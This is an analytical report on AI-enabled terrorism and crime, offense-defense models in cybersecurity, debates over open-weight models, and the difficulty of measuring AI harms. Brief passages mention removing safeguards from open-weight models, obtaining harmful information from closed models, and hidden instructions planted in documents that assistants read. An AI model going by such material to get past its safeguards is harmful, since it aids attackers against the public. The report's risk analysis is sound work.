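The severity of attacks could rise much more with biological or chemical weapons, groups of coordinated drones or attacks on shared computer systems. In Ukraine, a single operator can now choose a target and let several drones coordinate the strike. If armed groups acquired this ability the way they acquired ordinary drone skills, one attacker could do the work of many. Biological weapons could cause far greater harm, but CSIS lists several constraints that would remain, including the need for laboratory equipment, materials,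 practical knowledge and a competent organization. AI would have to help with all of these to remove the barrier.

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts in terrorism to do so. An example shows why people disagree. Suppose AI led to ten more conventional attacks a year, each killing five people, and added a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that killed 100,000. The conventional attacks would kill 50 people a year, while the biological risk would add 100 expected deaths, twice as many. If the added chance were 1 in 10,000, the biological risk would add only 10 expected deaths, a fifth as many as the conventional attacks. The available evidence can't show which chance is closer to the truth, because an attack would be unlikely in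 any given decade under either.

### The case that AI changes little

The sceptics' best argument is that a lack of information never held terrorists back. Bomb-making instructions have been freely available for decades, but sophisticated attacks have not become common. Plotters failed because they could not get materials, lacked practice, panicked or attracted the police. An AI adviser that explains things more clearly does not remove those obstacles.

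Terrorist groups also have reasons to avoid new methods. A failed attack can expose members, waste scarce money and embarrass the group in front of its supporters, while practice and testing give the police more chances to notice. CSIS therefore expects the effects of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary." David Wells, whom Kempkey and colleagues cite, reviewed the public cases in September 2025 and found that terrorists' use of AI was mostly experimental and that no case involved a capability that would have been hard to get another way. Europol's figures for 2024 fit this view. Attacks in the EU were mostly arson, bombings, stabbings and shootings, and extremists used generative AI for propaganda and hate speech.

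Earlier warnings about terrorists' weapons also led to harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and that fear helped lead to the invasion of Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Over the next two decades, terrorists produced only crude weapons of mass destruction. Preparing for an imagined attack also leaves a government with less money and attention for more likely ones.

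The same article argues that the danger is real this time, partly because the warnings come from AI industry leaders and not from politicians. That isn't a strong reason, since industry leaders can gain from making their products seem powerful. A better argument is that a chatbot is more useful than a manual for hands-on work because it can help someone find out why something failed. The former Boko Haram members say they used it this way.

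The evidence so far supports the sceptics on lone attackers, because no documented case clearly shows that AI was decisive. Their argument is weaker for established groups with many fighters. CSIS itself accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group carries out many attacks. Most of the sceptics' evidence also predates capable agents, so it can't show whether agents will help with the practical steps that advice alone doesn't help with.

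### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on October 15, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a large cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem imagines that something has already gone wrong and works back to the decisions that allowed it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

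In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper explained that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attack to involve biology, chemistry or computer systems, areas that companies and government institutes already test. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which only its developer can run. He thinks developers can make closed models very secure by combining safeguards in the model, filters on its answers and monitoring of users.

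The expectation about the type of attack is easy to check and could well be wrong. A vehicle or conventional bomb can injure more than 50 people, and attackers have more experience with both than with cyberattacks. As of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. However, a cyberattack might be more likely to reach the billion-dollar threshold, since one flaw in widely used software can disrupt thousands of organizations without killing anyone.

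The expectation about the model is harder to test. If an attacker gets help from a closed model, people will probably conclude afterwards that its safeguards were poor, and then no outcome could contradict the prediction. This is a practical problem because GAO's investigators got usable information from closed models of four large companies. To test the prediction, someone would have to rate each model's safeguards before an attack, as Tech Against Terrorism has begun to do. After the attack, investigators would also have to identify the model used. That is easiest when a company holds the records and hardest when the model ran on the attacker's own computer.

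## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Both a gang and a hospital can use an AI agent to find flaws in the hospital's software. The effect of cheap agents on security therefore depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change as attackers and defenders spend more, even if their spending grows at the same rate. People often treat the balance as a fixed ratio, but if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the attacker may need more or less than $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. A tool that does the same work for a tenth of the price has much the same effect as a tenfold budget, and both sides can buy it.

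### A system with 100 flaws

Their computer example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users do not. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. On average, the attacker then has

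*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, that is 9 if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds them all.

An attacker may need only one way in. If each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *q*, independently of the other, the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it with probability *q*(1 − *q*). The attacker has at least one usable flaw among the 100 with probability

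1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰⁰

The second column of the table gives this probability. The other two columns show what happens if the defender repairs slowly or never looks for flaws.

| *q* | Defender fixes every flaw found | Defender fixes 90% of them in time | Defender never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
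| 0.99 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If attackers and defenders get better at finding flaws at the same rate, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. While both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so attackers can use almost every flaw they find. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, defenders leave very few for attackers to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little because attackers go around it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

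### What the simple model leaves out

Defenders lose the later advantage if they do not act, a point Murphy and Stone make about organizations that neglect security. Worldwide spending on cyberdefense was on course to reach $213 billion in 2025, but was very uneven. Google has used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers fixed it before it reached the public. A company like that may benefit when attackers and defenders both have better tools. A clinic that never checks its systems is in the last column, where better tools help only the attacker.

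Fixing flaws slowly does almost as much damage as failing to find them. A defender who finds 999 of 1,000 flaws but fixes only 90% of those in time still leaves the attacker a near-certain way in. The break-ins Anthropic described in 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as neglected updates, which suggests many victims struggled more with repairs and routine precautions than with finding flaws.

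The attacker's chance of success also depends on how skilled each side is. It is 39% if the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker finds only half, and nearly 100% if those rates are reversed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. That is harder to accept with agents, because they write a lot of code, which can contain new flaws. If a system grew from 100 flaws to 1,000 while each side found 99.9% of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one that the defender missed would rise from 10% to 63%.

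Some omissions make the model too pessimistic about defense. For example, it ignores that an attack may need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-day flaws in Windows. At *q* = 0.01, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw, but only about a 2% chance of finding at least four.

The two sides may also find the same flaws, which helps the defender. At *q* = 0.01, a correlation of 0.5 between their discoveries cuts the attacker's chance from 63% to 39%. Dependence on a few AI models makes failures more likely to coincide, but it could help here because a defender who runs the same model as the attacker will probably find many of the same flaws. An attacker can reduce that benefit by using a different model.

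There is little evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study that supports the view that attackers seldom rediscover flaws that defenders have found, but they call it inconclusive, and it predates capable agents. They do not estimate how many flaws real systems contain or what share each side finds, and they call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. The model explains why better tools could help both a gang and a well-run company, but it can't place any particular organization on the curve.

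### When an attack stops being worthwhile

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, model. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and repairing damage, and the attacker sees that choice before deciding how hard to search. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the economics could apply more widely.

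Both sides race to find a flaw. If the attacker wins, the attacker profits until the defender repairs the breach. The attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs breaches, *v* is what the attacker earns per day of access, *r* is how quickly one unit of search effort finds the flaw, and *c* is the cost of that unit.

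Suppose access is worth $1,000 a day, a unit of effort costs $100 and each unit finds flaws at a rate of 0.1 a day. To deter the attack, the product of the defender's daily rates of finding flaws and repairing breaches must then be at least 1. A defender who takes two days on average to find a flaw and half a day to repair a breach has rates of 0.5 and 2, which is just enough. If agents cut the cost of effort to $10, the product must be at least 10. With the same defenses, the attacker searches and has about a 68% chance of getting in. To deter the attack again, the defender would have to do one task ten times as fast or both about 3.2 times as fast.

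The defender may decide that deterrence isn't worth the cost. If repair speed is fixed, deterrence is worth paying for only if raising the discovery rate by one costs no more than *L* × *c* / (2 × *v* × *r*), where *L* is the defender's own loss per day of a breach. A tenfold fall in the attacker's costs cuts that limit to a tenth, so cheaper attacks make deterrence less worthwhile for the defender as well as harder to achieve. A company whose customers bear most of the harm has a small *L*, which helps explain the underinvestment that Murphy and Stone describe.

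Majumdar and Chavan also prove that repeated testing eventually closes every flaw in a finite system, provided that each remaining flaw always has some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work and later updates do not undo them. The time needed depends much more on how hard the flaws are to find than on how many there are. If each flaw has a 5% daily chance of being found, 185 days are enough to be 99% sure of having fixed 100 flaws, and 323 days are enough for 100,000. At a 1% daily chance, 100 flaws would need up to 922 days by the same formula.

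Defenders also benefit if one repair fixes a whole family of flaws. If a tester checks one of 100 possible attacks at random each round, covering them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29 rounds.

These results depend on conditions about repairs that often fail in practice. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards. If a system keeps gaining new abilities, defenders may eventually fix each flaw but always have others left to fix. To use the deterrence threshold, a company would also have to know what attackers earn and spend, which criminals don't disclose.

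Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, study a population that changes over time. Each member chooses whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, and tends to copy members who do better. Attacking a defended target pays only until the defense works with a probability above

1 − *c*/*b*

where *c* is the cost of an attack and *b* is what a successful one brings in. If a break-in is worth $5,000 and costs $2,000 to attempt, a defense that works just over 60% of the time makes it unprofitable. At $50 an attempt, the defense has to work more than 99% of the time.

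In simulations where any member of a population can meet any other, attackers and defenders coexist under a wide range of conditions. When each member deals only with its four nearest neighbors, defenders form clusters and secure behavior dominates much more often. The defenders' advantage depends on attacks staying local. The criminals and hacktivists of 2026 chose victims across the internet, so opportunistic crime is closer to the first setting. Local networks may better describe attacks that pass from a supplier to its customers.

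The authors chose the costs and benefits. In one of the settings they present as favorable to defense, an attack costs exactly as much as a successful one brings in, so attackers could not profit even from an undefended target. The simulations show that network structure can matter, but not how much it protects real companies.

### Should defenders build attacking agents?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers. Agents make small targets worth attacking, and attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

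Many defensive tools look for flaws without predicting which ones attackers will use or how. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to train agents that attack, keep them inside audited test environments, and release only defensive agents that have learned from the attacking ones. In the 100-flaw model, this would raise the defender's chance of finding a flaw to the attacker's level. It would not help organizations that never look for flaws or are slow to fix them.

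The proposal also creates a risk that attackers will obtain the agents. Attackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release for security testing. Zhuo and colleagues would not release their agents openly, but they argue that restrictions on AI models fail because even restricted models can leak. Their attacking agents could leak too.

The case for using AI agents to attack one's own systems depends on defenders learning more from the agents than attackers would gain if one escaped, and nobody has measured either amount. A useful first step would be to compare break-ins at organizations that regularly attack their own systems with break-ins at similar organizations that don't.

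### Where the cyber picture does not transfer

Software is unusually easy to defend in one respect, because one fix can reach millions of computers at almost no cost. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defenders eventually gain the advantage if fully protecting a point stops nearly every attack there and enough spending can protect every point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, which is about 2.5 in an attack of 10 and about 25 in an attack of 100, so the attacker keeps gaining even when the number of interceptors grows as fast as the number of missiles. Drones may be easier to defend against in large numbers, since defending drones can hover and block several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel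 and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave phishing, pathogens and terrorism for later research.

Unlike a software flaw, susceptibility to fraud can't be patched. Warning one customer doesn't protect the next, and someone who sees through one story may believe another. But stolen money has to pass through a limited number of banks and exchanges, so defenders may gain more from agents that monitor payments than from agents that warn potential victims.

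After a biological attack, a disease can spread without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. AI that speeds up vaccine design would not shorten those steps by the same amount. But an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can intervene before any disease spreads.

A city cannot guard every street against a stabbing or a vehicle attack. More guards at one building may move an attack to another, so police mostly protect the public by finding plotters in advance. AI's effect on these attacks therefore depends on whether it helps investigators detect plotters more than it helps plotters avoid detection.

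In persuasion, attackers and defenders compete for the same people's attention rather than race to find the same flaw. If both sides produce ten times as many messages, neither may move opinion much further. Defenders can do more by limiting fake accounts than by answering every argument, though fake accounts are harder to detect when the agents running them behave less alike.

The history of warfare offers limited guidance. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technology rarely shifts the balance, because a long record of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. If weapons make attacks easier and countries respond by spending more on defense, deaths can stay level even though security has become more expensive.

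### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People who agree that agents can help attackers still disagree about how widely the most capable models should be available. Bostrom gives the most worrying argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not remove the materials, and if it tried to ban the research, other scientists would rediscover the method. Eventually a few people would destroy cities.

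Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

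Widely available AI agents could greatly increase the danger of mass killing even if people's motives stayed the same. Suppose one adult in 10 million would cause mass death if they could, which is 500 people among five billion adults. If a weapon needs a skill that one adult in 100,000 has, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.005. If agents gave the skill to one adult in 1,000, the number would be 0.5, and if they gave it to everyone, it would be 500.

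Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks full protection against such inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A period of vulnerability can end if someone develops an affordable defense.

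### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply their view that AI is a "normal technology" to misuse. They accept that attackers can adopt AI faster than ordinary companies because attackers don't need to reorganize a business first. They propose responding with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

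Their main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. Such tools have long outperformed people at some of this work. They include fuzzers, which feed programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone can download these tools, but they came to be used mostly for defense because companies could run them on their own systems with better access than an outsider has. For a time during the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

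Fuzzers are a useful precedent, but agents can do more. A fuzzer can reveal that a program crashes. Turning that crash into an attack takes more work, and agents can now do some of it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are at real risk. They want funding to help these organizations, including with AI-assisted testing and rewards for people who report flaws. For biological risks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

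Kapoor and Narayanan oppose long-term efforts to keep capable models out of circulation. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in uranium, but competitors can match a leading AI model within months. As models became cheaper, restrictions would need to become broader, eventually covering research and publication, and one technical advance could still undo them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help briefly. They also acknowledge that the weakness of their own proposal is that it requires many agencies and organizations to cooperate and spend money, which the US government has been slow to arrange.

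### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes a way to use short delays without relying on permanent control. Training the best model becomes more expensive each year, but reproducing a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Regulators can enforce a rule on the most advanced systems by monitoring a small number of large computing clusters. To stop everyone from obtaining a fixed ability, such as help with hacking a power grid, they would have to monitor ever more people and ever smaller computers.

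Toner therefore treats the gap between leading and widely available models as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For example, companies can add new defensive abilities to ordinary security software, and governments can prepare for outbreaks. Delaying open releases or predicting a dangerous ability earlier lengthens the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

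The lag of open-weight models is the most direct available measure of the buffer. In computer security, the latest estimates are four to seven months, which is long enough to install an update but often too short to replace a hospital's old systems. The 185 days in the repair example falls within that range, but the example assumes that the defender starts at once and every repair works.

Using only part of the buffer may not be enough to protect defenders. Suppose they fix 90 of 100 flaws before a capable model becomes public, after which each side finds any remaining flaw with probability 0.5. The attacker still has a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If defenders had fixed 99 flaws, the chance would be 25%. These figures assume that the two sides search independently, but an attacker who uses the same model as the defender may struggle to find the same difficult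 flaws.

The published lag can also differ from the time defenders actually have. They have more time if they can predict an ability before any model has it, and less if criminals use closed models through stolen accounts or find a new method that suddenly makes an older open-weight model more useful. Toner warns that the buffer could be inadequate if several threats arrive together or defenses take too long to build. She does not claim that it would protect people against AI systems that escape human control.

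In cybersecurity, the evidence supports using the buffer to strengthen defenses more than it supports permanent restrictions, because open models are only months behind and software fixes can spread quickly. The case for delay is stronger in biology, where medicines and other defenses take longer to prepare. Toner accepts targeted delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan would accept pre-release evaluations that give defenders more time, so they differ little in practice. They disagree more with Bostrom about whether society can build an adequate defense in time once the most dangerous abilities become easy to obtain.

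### What evidence would change the balance of the argument

Bostrom's hypothesis would gain support if controlled trials found that untrained people could use agents to do dangerous work that previously required a team, and that even well-funded defenses failed to stop them. A cheap and reliable defense against each new danger would count against it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If each decade had a 5% chance of producing an invention like his easy bomb, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of going eight decades without one.

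The case for resilience would be stronger if successful attacks on organizations with good defenses stayed level or fell as open-weight models improved, especially if hospitals and schools that received help did better than similar ones that didn't. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would be weaker if well-defended organizations suffered growing losses despite spending more. Failed attacks would need to be counted too, because successful ones could rise when attackers make more attempts against the same defenses.

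Testers could study the adaptation buffer by recording which flaws a leading closed model can find in a sample of systems, then checking those systems again when an open-weight model reaches the same ability. If defenders had fixed most of the flaws and later suffered fewer break-ins than others, the delay would have been useful. If most of the flaws remained, defenders would have had time to fix them but not used it. If criminals had exploited the flaws before then, the lag between closed and open models would have overstated how much time defenders had.

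## What can be measured, and what cannot

Researchers who want to compare break-ins at well-defended and neglected organizations, or before and after the release of an open-weight model, need to know how many attacks happened and whether AI was involved. Police, courts and companies seldom collect both kinds of information. Most available figures count proxies for harm, such as complaints, news stories or closed accounts, which can rise or fall while the harm stays the same.

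### Why a real effect can stay hidden

Few official records have a field for whether AI was used. A court clerk logs the parties and the amount in dispute, and a detective logs the amount stolen, but neither usually has a reason to ask what software anyone used.

Causes other than AI also affect the totals that would reflect its effects. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans' reported losses to internet crime reached $20.9 billion in 2025. The yearly increases from 2021 to 2025 were about 64%, 49%, 21%, 33% and 26%. If AI had added five percentage points to one of those increases, the effect would be impossible to detect among swings this large. The 26% rise in 2025 is evidence against a sudden, very large increase in AI-enabled fraud that year, but not against a moderate one.

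Many victims never go to the police. *Bad data worse predictions*, published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, puts the share of crimes unknown to the police as high as 67% for criminal damage and 61% for threats. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. If 40% of fraud victims report the crime and a publicity campaign raises that to 50%, reports rise by a quarter even if the number of frauds stays the same.

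Reports of romance fraud in Britain rose by 29% in 2025, and police attributed part of the rise to victims' growing awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*. Reports of investment fraud rose by 31%, and Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) notes that the timing of such reports depends on when victims realize what has happened. Britain also replaced its national reporting service in December 2025, as City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud* notes, so figures from before and after then may not be comparable.

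### Crime figures with an AI label

The FBI introduced an "AI Related" label for complaints in its 2025 figures. It covers any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence." The label applied to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The FBI did not collect this information for 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot yet show a trend.

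PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* treats the figure as an undercount because it includes only complaints that mention AI. In investment fraud, victims linked AI to $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of these frauds did not use AI. The FBI's definition could also lead to overcounting, since it could include someone who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme even if the scheme used no AI.

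According to the City of London Police, British reports in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The American count is about 23 times the British one, although the United States has about five times as many people. Differences in how the two countries collect reports probably explain much of that gap. Recording also varies within Britain, where CREST's *From narratives to insight* describes inconsistent practices and missing fields across 43 police forces.

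Reported ransomware losses are too low, whether or not AI was involved. Victims reported $32 million in losses in 2025, across 3,611 complaints. That total normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. A hospital that refused to pay the ransom but lost a week of work might add nothing to the total.

### Company reports and incident databases

Threat-intelligence reports count the misuse that a company noticed on its own service. A company that doubles its number of reviewers will probably ban more accounts even if misuse stays level. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes this bias in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures and adds that the companies' criteria may change over time. A company can also ban an account before anyone is harmed, so the number of bans does not measure the number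 of victims.

If criminals moved from commercial chatbots to downloaded models, which no company can monitor, the companies' counts of misuse would fall while crime stayed level or rose. American companies' reports would already miss most attacks made with ARTEX, because most of those attacks relied on DeepSeek models.

Incident databases are broader. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

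The databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and noted that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the same point about technical incidents in which nobody dies. A database built from news reports would probably include a lawsuit over a death but miss ten thousand additional benefit claims.

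Public attention distorts the trend as well. When AI is in the news, journalists report more incidents, and as AI becomes routine, they ignore incidents they would once have covered. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

Some of the OECD's entries on AI incidents are wrong. Researchers from the US Department of Homeland Security showed Congress that AI models without safeguards could write instructions for terrorist attacks. In the OECD's entry on this event, *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions*, an AI system labeled it an incident with "realized harm," although it was a demonstration.

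Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In symbols,

recorded incidents = *E* × *h* × *r*

where *E* is exposure (how much people use the systems), *h* is the harm per use and *r* is the share of harms that someone records. If use doubles, recording rises by half and harm per use falls by a third, the count still doubles, because 2 × 1.5 × ⅔ = 2. A reader of the database would conclude that AI had become more dangerous when each use had become safer.

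They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. If both exposure and harm per use are growing, the problem is escalating, but if harm per use falls while exposure grows, safeguards may be working. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The trial of the method, on chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, also shows that the number of entries can differ greatly from the number of cases. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 2025 entries summarized many conversations, so the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

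### Security companies and criminal forums

Security companies publish many of the most quoted figures on AI-enabled crime. They sell protection against it, so they have reason to define it broadly and little reason to publish a survey that finds no problem. A survey that asks managers whether they have faced "AI-powered attacks" measures what managers believe, since an intrusion seldom reveals which tools the attacker used. Even neutral surveys can be unclear. Stein points out that user surveys often fail to separate agents from chatbots.

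Academic work on criminal forums offers a partial check. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. It found plenty of interest in AI but very little disruption. Skilled criminals used AI to check code and look things up, as they had done with ordinary websites. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI. The main changes came in businesses that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

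This picture is much less alarming than Flashpoint's, although both are based on what criminals write online. But Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before attackers began using ARTEX, and they did not study organized crime groups or governments, which may not discuss their methods on forums. Their evidence is good for ordinary forum users up to early 2026 but weak for the more serious attacks that came later.

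### Trials and simulated societies

Only controlled trials, of the sources used here, can isolate AI's effect, because they assign access to AI at random. But trials of difficult tasks are usually small. The mid-2025 biology trial had 153 novices and would have needed about 640 for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The persuasion experiments could include thousands of people because each conversation took only minutes.

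Trials also go out of date. If researchers take a year to run and publish one, open-weight models will probably have overtaken the model they tested. And no ethical trial can measure the final step of a crime, so researchers have to guess to what extent better plans lead to more attacks.

Simulations avoid that problem, because language-model agents can trade, argue or spread rumors without hurting anyone. Lee and colleagues argue, however, that no existing system is yet a valid society of agents. Such a society needs agents that:

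- pursue their own objectives, even against one another
- live under shared rules
- make their own decisions
- are numerous enough, and interact for long enough, to produce collective patterns.

One simulation of 10,000 agents produced polarization, but the agents shared cooperative goals and the designers fixed the rules. Market experiments gave agents competing goals, but often included only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population, but researchers can't tell from its public posts whether the agents or their users decided what to write.

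Even a simulation that met all four conditions might not match real life. To find out, researchers would have to use it to predict something about a real market or platform and then check the prediction. Until they do, they can use simulations to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often it will happen.

### How long a rare harm takes to show

Even perfect records would not be enough to measure AI's effect on rare harms. Suppose major attacks happen at random an average of 2 times a year, and AI doubles that rate to 4. Researchers count attacks for *T* years before and *T* years after the change. They want only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling (80% power).

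The square root of a random count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the average. This gives

*T* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2(√λ₂ − √λ₁)²)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the old and new yearly rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 2 and 4, *T* is about 11 years on each side, or 22 in total.

If researchers knew the old rate exactly, they would need only about six years of data after the change to detect a doubling. Six years at the old rate would bring 12 attacks on average, and 20 or more only about 2% of the time. Doubling the rate would raise the average to 24 and the chance of 20 or more to about 82%.

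The wait for a doubling depends heavily on how common the harm is.

| Old rate per year | Time needed before and after | Time needed after, if the old rate is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 228 years each | 114 years |
| 2 | 11 years each | 6 years |
| 20 | 14 months each | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 8 days each | 4 days |

These times are too short for attacks, because one attack can inspire others. If this clustering doubled the variance, the 11 years would become about 23. During that time, wars, laws and several generations of AI models would also change the rate.

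A period without incidents is weak evidence about the rate of rare harms. If nothing happens for *n* years, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. Three years without a major AI-enabled attack are therefore consistent with a true rate of almost one a year. If the rate rose from one attack in 50 years to one in 10, the chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 94% to 74%.

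Chance has little effect on counts of frequent harms. With a million complaints a year, it moves the total by only about 0.1%, so a large AI effect should become visible quickly, and not seeing one would be real evidence against it. The difficulty is that other causes also move the total. If a few percent more victims complained, the total would change many times more than it does by chance.

Researchers can also count events that come before a rare harm. If extremists make 20 attempts for every 2 major attacks, a doubling of attempts would show up in about 14 months, provided police detected the same share of plots throughout.

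### Records that would help

The FBI's crime records now have a basic AI field, and British police count reports in which victims name AI. Such a field would be more useful if it recorded what the victim believed separately from what investigators found, and included an "unknown" option. A report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposes an AI Crime Taskforce that would collect police data on criminal groups' use of AI, according to DecisionMarketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, about the same report, describes that use as early but accelerating.

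A few places require AI incidents to be reported. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which need not combine or publish them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious incidents, and the reports are not made public. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws would produce a count of small frauds or floods of court filings.

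So far, AI companies have mostly published selected cases of misuse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect far fuller records than public databases hold, but outsiders cannot analyze them. If companies published monthly totals of the accounts they ban, with the reason for each ban and the number of accounts reviewed, researchers could tell whether a rise in bans came from more misuse or more checking.

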